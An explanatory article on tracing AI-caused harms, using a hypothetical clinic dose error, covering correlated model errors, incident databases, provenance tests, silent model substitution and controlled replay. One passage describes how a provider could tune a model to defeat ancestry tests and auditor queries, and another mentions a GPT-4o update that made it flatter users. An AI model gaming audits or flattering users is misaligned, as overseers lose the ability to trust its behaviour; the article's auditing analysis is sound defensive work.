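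The study measured trends over time and did not compare suppliers, so it does not show that a case-control study would fail. But incidents were reported after an average delay of 170 days, and a provider may replace a model several times in that period. An investigator who relied on the reporting date could easily assign a case to the wrong model version.

### Unrelated models with the same errors

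A shared error is weak evidence of a common source, unlike a shared strain in a disease outbreak, because unrelated language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

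On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and a shared architecture with about 8. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and architectures. Random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and a mistake in the answer key would make several good models look wrong together. Even so, the finding undermines the assumption that models from different companies fail independently.

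*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The correlation barely changed when the analysis left out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Part of it probably comes from surprising outcomes, which make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models in both studies are now old, but if more accurate models do make more similar errors, the errors of newer models may be even more similar.

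The same dose error on two base models therefore need not come from a shared supplier. The errors at the four affected clinics that use other models might occur because many language models tend to replace an unusual dose with a common one. This tendency would spread cases across suppliers, so no single component would stand out.

An investigator can also make the opposite mistake and treat one source as two. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model, text-unicorn, and a model from the company Writer, palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. If two models have an undisclosed common origin, an investigator who lists them as separate components may miss it.

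### What the incident databases contain

Public databases are the obvious place to look for cases, and they have grown quickly. The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports about them in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined the AIID with AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies, and a news-based monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). After removing duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, more than two-thirds of them from the OECD monitor.

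The AI Incident Database (AIID) was not designed for tracing components. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes four core fields for the parties and technology in an incident: the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, those harmed, and the "implicated systems". Editors can name a product or model in the last field, but it has no separate places for a base model, a fine-tune, retrieval data or a host. Many older records name no system, and the guide does not require editors to add one when they revise a record for another reason. It also warns researchers that a system named in 2022 may differ technically from one with the same name in 2026.

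AIAAIC has fields for the system's name, technology and purpose. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that AIAAIC and the AIID had incompatible structures and that both lacked the fields needed to analyse causes and context thoroughly. The AIID hosts a scheme that classifies technical causes of failure, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied it to the whole database. Ezell and colleagues add that public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools, much of which companies regard as sensitive.

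| What a case-control study needs | What the AIID offers |
|---|---|
| A description of the failure | A short summary, with source reports attached |
| The product or model | A field for it, often empty in older records |
| The exact version | No dedicated field |
| Fine-tune, retrieval data, prompts and host | No dedicated fields |
| Unaffected deployments | None |

The AIID defines a "variant" as a separate incident that involves the same system as a known one, with similar causes and harm. Editors can apply the label only if they know the system in both incidents. Otherwise, the guide recommends a looser link. Incidents at two clinics with the same hidden base model would therefore not count as variants until somebody had found the connection.

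Editors must not name a developer just because its products are common in the market. This rule leaves gaps in the records, but guesses would be worse for anyone looking for a shared source, because editors would tend to guess the most popular company, which would then appear to be the source of many of the incidents.

In some categories, many incidents have no named provider or deployer. Allmendinger and colleagues found neither for 1,706 of 3,828 incidents involving malicious use, or 45%. They also matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. Including the suppliers of components inside other firms' products added only 53 incidents. This may be because reports seldom name upstream suppliers, but the check also left out companies that don't file with the regulator, including OpenAI, so the true number of upstream links is certainly higher.

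*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the AIID's incidents. A cluster in the database may reflect what those submitters were watching for.

### Outbreak methods applied to AI so far

Several researchers have borrowed methods from public health. *AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes governing and explaining advanced AI systems by applying population-level surveillance to their outputs, much as epidemiologists can act on statistical evidence before anyone understands the biology. Abraham and colleagues adapt disease surveillance. They correct for late reporting, media attention and the scale of use, then have experts judge which of six phases a type of incident has reached. Mengesha and colleagues separate growth in use from growth in harm per use, so that a system does not look dangerous merely because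 it is popular.

The last two frameworks come closest to an outbreak investigation, but both assess whether a kind of harm is increasing. A health agency would ask that before looking for a contaminated farm. Neither framework compares the components of affected and unaffected deployments.

Better reporting would help with the component lists. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the largest models to report certain incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), an October 2026 memo on the act from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argues that reporting should cover the whole deployment supply chain. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run their own copies, and the developer has no way to observe what goes wrong. If B were such a model, its provider might know nothing about any of the 140 clinics.

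Matias and Zhang also call for common standards for reporting and analyzing incidents, and for systems that make reporting cheaper, because the law gives some companies a reason to avoid it. Selective reporting would distort a search for a common source. If F's vendor persuaded half of its affected customers not to report, the table would show 17 cases with F instead of 34, and the odds ratio within B would fall from 68 to 34. F would still stand out here, but a weaker association might disappear. Even if every failure were reported, the reports would fill in only the affected half of the table. A regulator would also have to collect component lists from deployers that had nothing to report.

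## Testing which model was running and what it descends from

An investigator who compares clinics by component relies on the names suppliers give their models, which can be wrong or out of date. Food investigators have a check that doesn't depend on labels, called subtyping, which uses laboratory measurements to tell closely related strains of bacteria apart.

### How laboratories match bacteria

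PulseNet, the network that detects outbreaks across American states, has compared bacteria since 1996. It now links 83 laboratories in the United States and more than 100 abroad, according to *About Whole Genome Sequencing* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Identifying an outbreak once took up to 39 days and now takes about 16.

Since July 2019, PulseNet's laboratories have sequenced most of each sample's DNA and compared samples gene by gene. *Validation of Core and Whole-Genome Multi-Locus Sequence Typing Schemes* (2025) describes the procedure for *E. coli*. Software checks 2,513 core genes, each found in at least 95% of a set of reference strains. Genes come in slightly different versions, called alleles. The distance between two samples is the number of core genes at which their alleles differ, so samples that differ at four core genes are four alleles apart.

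Bacteria mutate as they multiply, so patients who ate the same lettuce may carry bacteria a few alleles apart. Laboratories therefore use a cut-off. For the *E. coli* that cause the most serious illness, PulseNet's national definition of a cluster is five or more cases within 60 days that differ by 0 to 10 alleles. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Prioritization of Whole Genome Sequencing Clusters for Investigation* recommends a tighter range of 0 to 5 alleles within 60 days for local outbreaks. Most foodborne outbreaks fall within 0 to 2 alleles, so the department advises investigators to look for a common source among identical samples before adding more distant ones.

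In *Interpretation of Whole-Genome Sequencing for Enteric Disease Surveillance and Outbreak Investigation*, Besser, Carleton and colleagues (2019) warn that closely related strains suggest a common source, but that other evidence is needed to confirm it. A match also doesn't show the direction of spread. If a cook and her customers carry the same strain, she may have infected them, or they may all have eaten the same badly stored ingredient.

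They also reject a single cut-off for every setting. *E. coli* in food left warm could go through 96 rounds of replication in a day, while a strain of *Salmonella* in a cereal plant caused outbreaks in 1998 and 2008 with no change detected by the older laboratory method. Some outbreaks involve several unrelated strains at once, so investigators can't exclude a patient on genetic distance alone. The Minnesota department adds that cases with closely matching bacteria often have different sources.

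### Looking for inherited behaviour

An investigator with two models' weight files can check whether they are identical by computing a hash of each, a short string that depends on the file's entire contents. Matching hashes confirm an exact copy. But any change to the weights changes the hash, so comparing hashes can't distinguish a fine-tune of a base model from an unrelated model.

Other tests can detect related models by comparing their internal workings. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) mentions methods that use gradients, which show how a model's output responds to small changes in its weights, and statistics on how much attention the model gives to different parts of its input. These methods need the suspect model's weights, which outsiders rarely have once a company has deployed it, so most research focuses on inherited behaviour instead.

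Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, test whether one model descends from another by looking for inherited wrong answers. As the previous section explained, unrelated models often make the same mistakes, so the test needs mistakes peculiar to one model. The possible ancestor, called the source, answers 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public test called MMLU. It answers each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, which shows whether it prefers a particular answer or just a particular letter. The researchers keep questions on which the source chooses the same wrong answer more than half the time and an unrelated model chooses it less than half the time. They rank these by how strongly the source prefers its wrong answer and how rarely the unrelated model shares it, and keep the top 40.

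The suspect model then answers the 40 questions in all four orders, giving 160 answers. Its alignment score is

A(S, T) = m ÷ 160,

where S is the source, T is the suspect and m is the number of times T repeats S's wrong answer. An answer that the software can't read counts as a mismatch.

In one comparison, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained to follow instructions matched its parent's choice on 39 of the 40 selected questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a separately trained model from the same company, matched it on 10. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21, so the selected questions distinguished the two models much more clearly.

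The main experiment covered 770 pairs of models, 98 related and 672 unrelated. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.967, which means a randomly chosen related pair had a 96.7% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. With the threshold set to allow at most 1% false positives, the test detected 87.8% of the related pairs. That limit allowed at most six false positives among the 672 unrelated pairs, so the false positive rate is based on very few errors. The models had between 1.7 billion and 14 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards.

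The researchers also tested the method after adding system prompts, role-play instructions and retrieved passages, and varying how randomly the model chose its words. Over 1,260 pairs, it detected 93.5% of the related ones at the same false positive limit. This suggests the method could work on a model inside a clinic's assistant. But an assistant that only turns prescriptions into patient instructions may not answer quiz questions. The investigator would then need the clinic or its vendor to give her direct access to the model.

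A high score doesn't show which model descends from the other. Zhang and colleagues count any two models from the same family as related, including two fine-tunes of one parent. Release dates may show which came first.

### Tests that need less, and one that needs more

Zhang and colleagues need the source's token probabilities to choose their questions (a token is a word or part of a word). Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only the ability to query both models. They give the models the same short random prompts and record the next token each one produces. The similarity is

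μ = prompts on which both models give the same token ÷ total prompts.

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so a 20% agreement rate means little on its own. The researchers also measure the suspect's agreement with several unrelated control models, and they report a match only if the suspect agrees with the candidate ancestor significantly more often than with every control. On two collections with over 600 models in total, 90–95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the true matches.

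Ancestry tests need controls that resemble the models being compared. Otherwise, if two companies train separate models on similar data, the models' similarity will look like ancestry. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that such models can behave more like each other than like their actual descendants.

A test's accuracy also depends on the conditions in which it is run. When Zhang and colleagues gave plain prompts to base models and chat-style prompts to most of the suspects, the next-token test ranked related pairs below unrelated ones slightly more often than not. When every model got plain prompts, the test's AUC was 0.988, slightly better than Stemma's 0.965, but at a 1% false-positive rate it detected 82% of related pairs and Stemma detected 90%. An investigator should therefore check whether the published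 accuracy was measured in conditions similar to those of the investigation.

Kuditipudi and colleagues test for descent using the order of the training data. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, and models tend to predict text from late in training better than text from early in training. A suspect model that descends from a base model should therefore predict the base model's later training passages slightly better than the earlier ones. The researchers measure the probability that the suspect model gives each passage, then calculate the rank correlation between those probabilities and the passages' positions in the training order.

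Because the order was random, an independent model can show a correlation only by chance. The test therefore gives an exact p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the suspect model were independent. The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs 100,000 tokens of text for one family of models and 5 million for others. Across more than 40 fine-tunes, the p-value was at most 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. The three models with the weakest results escaped detection, but they had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

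The test results also contradict the public documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training. The documentation says that the developers removed duplicates from the training data, but the results strongly suggest that they trained the model on the version with duplicates.

This method gives better evidence of which model descends from which than matching answers does, because the suspect model must somehow depend on that particular training run. But that dependence may come through another company's fine-tune, and the test doesn't show how many steps lie in between. The test also requires the training data in order, and many developers keep that data private for commercial or copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

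Sometimes only the harmful text survives. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of identifying the model behind a text without querying it. One looks for phrases that the text shares with different stages of the training data, and needs several hundred thousand tokens. The other repeats the last part of training on reshuffled data and checks whether the text fits the original model unusually well. With 640 tokens from an unmodified model with 7 billion weights, the second method gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. In smaller experiments, it lost power after substantial fine-tuning. A single discharge page may run to a few hundred tokens, so it would seldom be enough to identify the base model behind a medical fine-tune.

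| What the test compares | Needed from the possible ancestor | Needed from the suspect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal workings | Weights | Weights | Hu and colleagues |
| Memory of training order | Training data in order | Token probabilities, or answers from which to estimate them | Kuditipudi and colleagues |
| Unusual wrong answers | Token probabilities | Text answers | Zhang and colleagues |
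| Next tokens | Text answers, plus control models | Text answers | Nikolić and colleagues |

### False matches in a long list of candidates

Testing for inherited wrong answers takes little computing time. On one graphics chip, Zhang and colleagues needed about four and a half minutes to prepare a source model's questions and 38 seconds to test a suspect model. At that speed, an investigator could test a clinic's model against 200 possible ancestors in about 17 hours.

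Suppose that all 200 are unrelated to the clinic's model. At a false positive rate of 1%, she should expect

200 × 0.01 = 2

false matches. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. A match from such a search is therefore weak evidence, even though the test is wrong about any one unrelated model only 1% of the time.

If the list also includes the real ancestor, which the test has an 88% chance of detecting, the investigator would expect on average 0.88 correct matches and 2 false ones, so only about 30% of matches would be correct. If purchase records or licences had narrowed the list to the real ancestor and four others, she would expect 0.88 correct matches and 0.04 false ones, and about 96% would be correct. The 90–95% precision that Nikolić and colleagues report would also fall if a larger share of the pairs were unrelated.

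She could also require a higher score for a match. To keep the chance of any false match across 200 tests at about 5%, each test would need a false positive rate of 0.05 ÷ 200, or 1 in 4,000. An experiment with 672 unrelated pairs is too small to show which score would achieve that. The training-order test works better here, because a p-value of 1 in 100 million is still only 1 in 500,000 after multiplying by 200. But she would need ordered training data from the developers of all 200 models.

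Besser and colleagues explain that a forensic laboratory can calculate the chance that two human DNA samples match by coincidence, because it can estimate the number of people and how common each genetic variant is. They write that nobody knows the corresponding figures for bacteria, which also keep changing. Nobody has a complete list of language models either, so the 1% rate applies only to models similar to those in the experiment. Zhang and colleagues say that a score should not be the only basis for attributing a model or taking enforcement action.

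### When the model changes but its name does not

Even if an investigator knows which model a clinic bought, she may not know which version wrote the faulty page. OpenAI's GPT-4o kept its name when an April 2025 update made it flatter users, and again when OpenAI rolled the update back within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a worse case involving xAI's Grok chatbot. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators in Europe and the United States acted, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version later fixed the problem.

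Some model names include a date, and researchers often treat these as fixed versions. Ristea and Mavroudis tested that assumption with a code that OpenAI attached to responses to identify the configuration of its servers. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes, split equally among six model names, four of them dated. Every request used the same prompt, settings and account. Requests to each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses.

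A new code may reflect only a change of hardware or serving software, without new weights or different behaviour. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers. Still, the result shows that one dated model name can refer to many configurations. OpenAI has since deprecated the code, and its newer interface doesn't include it.

Providers sometimes announce that one model will answer under another's name. In September 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek retired its V4 Pro model. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reported that requests for V4 Pro would go to the smaller V4.1 Flash from 14 September. A customer's software would keep working without code changes, so a clinic that had tested V4 Pro could start using Flash without noticing.

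Other switches depend on the request. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, according to *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese news outlet 蕃新聞. Anthropic notifies the user, and the response data include the name of the model that answered. A clinic would have to keep those data, because a printed page wouldn't show the switch.

Undisclosed changes are harder to find. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, in which 11 gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. A mismatch doesn't prove that a host substituted a cheaper model, since it may have quantised the right one. Researchers have developed several ways to test for such changes:

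- *One Token Is Enough* asks a model an everyday question many times and compares the distribution of its one-token answers with that of the advertised model.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest changes to settings tend to shift all the responses, whereas partial substitution adds individual responses that the advertised model would be unlikely to write.
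- Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, compare which software tools a model chooses to call. They detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models they tested.

Honest hosts can fail such tests. Some add their own system prompt, and Wang and colleagues found that this can change a model's text enough to make it look as if the host had substituted another model. Their own test wrongly reported a substitution in 7% of such cases.

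All these tests examine the service as it is when the investigator queries it. If she tests DeepSeek's V4 Pro in October, Flash will answer. To learn what was running in August, she needs either answers to the same questions saved in August or a version attestation, which is a verifiable record linking the output to the exact model and settings. A deployer could ask the same short set of questions every day and save the answers. This would not prove which model was running, but a sudden change in the answers would narrow down when the service changed.

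### The same model on faulty servers

The three overlapping faults that Anthropic found in September 2025 show why identifying the model is not enough to trace a harm. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that customers can buy access directly from the company or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The dates below come from InfoQ and from Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

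| Fault | Model | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, worse from 29 August |
| Misconfigured Google chips | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| Misconfigured Google chips | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

Anthropic attributed the problems entirely to its infrastructure. On 26 August, two clinics could have sent the same request to Sonnet 4 and had only one of the two processed on faulty hardware. If one clinic had received a wrong dose, a lineage test might have correctly identified Sonnet 4 without revealing the fault. A test of the same model on 20 September, after the repairs, would probably have found nothing wrong.

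The company needed time to separate the faults. On 9 September it reported two bugs, and its full account eight days later described three. It thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the bugs. An outside investigator would have had those reports but no access to the servers.

Software around the model can have a similar effect. Willison (2026) highlighted one of the faults that Anthropic found in its programming assistant in spring 2026. Anthropic meant the software to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but it kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. This made the model seem forgetful, although the model itself had not changed.

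### Merged, distilled and disguised models

Developers can merge models by combining their weights, so a family tree that gives each model one parent can be incomplete. A merged model may resemble both parents, or resemble each too weakly for a test to detect. Zhang and colleagues included merged models in their experiment but assigned each one to a single family, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test can find every parent. An investigator who stops at the first match may miss the parent that introduced the fault.

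Distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher), causes a different problem. The student may learn the teacher's habits without receiving any of its weights. In their experiment, Zhang and colleagues counted the model that the student had been before distillation as its correct ancestor. One example, judging by its name, was a Mistral model distilled from a DeepSeek model, which they counted only as a descendant of Mistral. Their results therefore don't show how well the test would find a teacher. Suppose the vendor of the clinic's fine-tune had used another company's model to write its practice discharge letters, and those letters contained wrong doses. A perfect ancestry test would lead to the base model, but the investigator would still have to find the company whose model wrote the letters.

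A provider that fears liability may also try to hide what it is running. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Nikolić and colleagues tested their methods against someone who changes a model to avoid detection. Stemma takes its questions from a public test, so a provider could train its model to answer those questions differently while leaving the rest of its behaviour largely unchanged. Private questions would make this harder. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that auditors disguise their questions as ordinary traffic by varying accounts, locations and patterns of use. They also warn that if a provider has tuned its model to the auditor's questions, no number of those questions will reveal the change.

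Extensive fine-tuning can also hide a model's ancestry, even when its maker isn't trying to. Hu and colleagues tested about 700 fine-tuned or quantised versions of five base models, and the descendants they missed had usually lost much of their general ability. A medical fine-tune that still works well is therefore less likely to escape detection than one that has lost general ability. But the tested models were ones that other people had published, and few of their makers would have been trying to hide anything.

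Even a correct match is little evidence of where a particular fault came from. Suppose a test shows that fine-tune F descends from base model B. F would inherit many of B's odd answers to general-knowledge questions whether or not B mishandles decimal points, and the wrong doses might come entirely from the vendor's letters. To show that F got its dosing error from B, an investigator would have to test B for that error. The match gives her reason to test B, and perhaps other models built on it.

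## Replaying an incident with one component changed at a time

To test whether a suspected component made a difference, an investigator can rerun the recorded incident both unchanged and with only that component replaced, then compare how often the harm occurs. Reading the transcript is not enough, because it shows what came before an error but not which part of it mattered.

### The procedure

The investigator first restores the recorded state of the clinic's discharge assistant: the same model and fine-tune, the same leaflets and protocols, the same system prompt and settings, and the prescription exactly as the tool returned it on the day of the incident. She then runs the unchanged system many times to see whether it still writes 5 mg for a prescription of 0.5 mg. If it never does, she has failed to restore something or the error is rare, and she can't yet learn anything by swapping components.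 Once the error recurs, she replaces one component with a reference version, leaves the rest alone and repeats the runs. The difference between the two error rates is the component's effect.

Replays of an incident can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random. They then restored each state and continued it with a fixed script, without a language model. The restored copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. Yet five copies of the same state always agreed with one another. The saved files had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once they saved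 this position too, every copy matched the original. An investigator should therefore check replays against the original record, not only against each other.

She also needs a control, because restarting a run can change its outcome. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online shop and collected 62 runs in which an AI agent had failed its task. They restored each run to the moment before a chosen step, had a second model replace one action, and let the original agent continue. For the control, they repeated the agent's own action from the same point. When they chose the step at random and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. The highest-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over its controls. In one run, the agent failed all five times with a correction from Gemini 3.8 Flash but succeeded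 three times out of five with its original action.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule, under which a step counts as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns failure into success. Without a control, a step can count as responsible when the rerun succeeded only by chance.

The back-office experiment also shows why running the system is worth the trouble. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the other models about where a run had gone wrong more often than any other model did, in 87% of cases, but it ranked only eighth at repairing the runs. (The differences between models were too small to be statistically reliable.)

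### What to put in the component's place

Deleting the outdated protocol can give the opposite result from updating it, as the first section explained. The choice of reference also matters for the fine-tune. Suppose the assistant writes a harmful dose in 40% of replays when it has its current fine-tune and an outdated protocol among its documents. The investigator tries three references for the fine-tune (the figures are invented).

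| Reference | Question | Harmful runs with the reference | Effect of the current fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's previous version | Did the last update cause this? | 38% | 2 points |
| A rival vendor's fine-tune | Would the competing product have avoided it? | 10% | 30 points |
| No fine-tune | Did fine-tuning matter at all? | 4% | 36 points |

The vendor can truthfully say that its update made almost no difference, and the clinic would also be right to say that the product made errors ten times as common.

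Some components can't simply be removed. A system can run without a fine-tune but not without a base model, and replacing the base model usually means replacing the fine-tune built on it too. Removing a document also shortens the context, so replacing it with a harmless document of the same length may give a fairer comparison.

She should count the specific harm, not just overall success. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that changing an agent's scaffolding often altered the type of failure instead of making all failures more or less common. A reference that never multiplies a dose by ten might leave the dose out, which could also hurt a patient.

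### When two components cause the harm together

In *When Agents Fail* (2026), which tested models in different scaffolding, a change of scaffolding could reverse the ranking of the models on the same benchmark. The clinic's fine-tune and outdated protocol might interact in a similar way. Suppose the investigator runs all four combinations and finds these rates of harmful output:

| | Without the protocol | With the protocol |
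|---|---|---|
| Without the fine-tune | 1% | 4% |
| With the fine-tune | 3% | 40% |

Together, the two components raise the rate by 39 points, from 1% to 40%. Removing the fine-tune from the failing system cuts the rate by 36 points, and removing the protocol cuts it by 37. Those effects add up to 73, far more than the whole rise. If she instead starts from the system with neither and adds one component, the effects are only 2 and 3 points. The discrepancy comes from the part of the rise that needs both components:

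40 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 34 points.

Removing either component eliminates all 34 points, so both removal tests count them. Adding one component alone produces none of them.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes the same double counting among the steps of an agent's run, and divides the effect using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain. The method considers every order in which the components could join the system, records how much each one adds when it joins, and averages the results. With two components there are two orders:

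- The fine-tune adds 3 − 1 = 2 points if it comes first and 40 − 4 = 36 if it comes second. Its share is (2 + 36) ÷ 2 = 19 points.
- The protocol adds 4 − 1 = 3 points if it comes first and 40 − 3 = 37 if it comes second. Its share is (3 + 37) ÷ 2 = 20 points.

The shares add up to 39. Each consists of the component's effect on its own plus half of the 34 points that need both.

The even split is a convention that the four rates don't require. The shares don't predict the effect of a repair either, because withdrawing the fine-tune would lower the error rate by 36 points, although its share is 19. The shares also don't give the probability that a component caused a particular patient's bleeding. By the reasoning in the first section, at least 36 of every 40 errors (90%) would not have happened without the fine-tune, and at least 37 of every 40 without the protocol.

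The shares depend on how the investigator lists the components. Suppose she counts the search tool that fetches the protocol as a third component, and the protocol has no effect unless the tool fetches it. The fine-tune's share falls from 19 points to 13.3, and the protocol and the search tool get 12.8 each, although the system is the same. A vendor could therefore shrink its share by persuading her to split the clinic's side into more components. The four rates don't have this weakness, so a report should always give them.

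Shah tested the method on artificial models of agent runs with known correct answers. When two steps caused a failure only in combination, the method assigned them shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and the total was within 0.001 of the correct 0.91. These tests confirm the arithmetic, but real systems are harder to restore and score.

### Why identical runs give different answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, the same input often produces different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman, all at temperature zero, produced 80 different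 answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The clinic's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also affect the answer, especially for models that reason at length before answering, because a small early difference can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that repeated runs of coding agents often diverged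 within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to quite different solutions.

Engineers can remove the rounding differences by fixing the order of the additions. With that change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, though a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. Engineers can also make deliberate randomness repeatable by fixing the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that accepts a seed with each request, so it repeats its answers even above temperature zero. The average slowdown is 34%.

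Few providers are likely to accept that slowdown in everyday service. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request needing exact repeatability could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, and observed that people mostly use deterministic serving for debugging and verification. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured losses of up to 74% with the usual method and developed a faster one. Their method still guarantees the same answer only with the same weights, hardware, software and numerical precision, so the guarantee doesn't cover an investigator who replays the clinic's request on different chips.

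Exact repeatability would also be of limited help to her. It could confirm that the restored system produces the same page the patient took home. But once she replaces the fine-tune, the probabilities change, and the same seed may lead to a different answer by chance, so she still needs many runs with different seeds to measure the fine-tune's effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask researchers to state whether their conclusion needs an exact replay or only the same distribution of outcomes, and to publish a measurement showing that they achieved the one they need.

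### How many runs are enough

If a failure occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure at one in a thousand, that chance reaches 95% when

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

Seeing the failure once is only the start, because she then has to compare two rates. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed with each version is

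n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs with each version |
|---|---|
| 4% and 40% | about 17 |
| 1% and 3% | about 770 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | about 7,800 |

The combined effect of the fine-tune and protocol could be detected in an afternoon, but detecting the small effect of the fine-tune alone would take hundreds of runs. The one-point gap between the Shapley shares of 19 and 20 is even smaller, equal to the gap between the 3% and 4% rates. Confirming it would take about 5,300 runs of each configuration.

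Researchers often use far fewer runs than a reliable comparison needs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. For a typical pairing, scores varied more between identical runs than average scores varied between pairings. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44% of the time, and separating the agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Switching to a larger model helped one agent more than twice as much as it helped the other two, so a team that tested the new model with a single agent would have misjudged its effect with the others.

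### Controlled replay in a customer-service system

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the food-delivery company Meituan uses replay on a customer-service agent that runs in seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. The company wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its own model, which has 31 billion weights, and planned to train it on the model's own mistakes. To do that, it had to identify what caused each mistake, because training the model on a mistake caused by a broken tool would teach it to work around the tool.

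An outside AI model reviews conversations continuously. When it confirms a failure, the system gathers the full conversation, the tool results, the instructions in force and any recent changes to them. Where feasible, it then replays the case, changing the model, the instructions, and the tools or surrounding software one at a time. Failures that it traces to the model become training data. Engineers or the owners of the instructions fix the others. If replay can't isolate a cause, the case keeps a "multi-cause or unknown" label.

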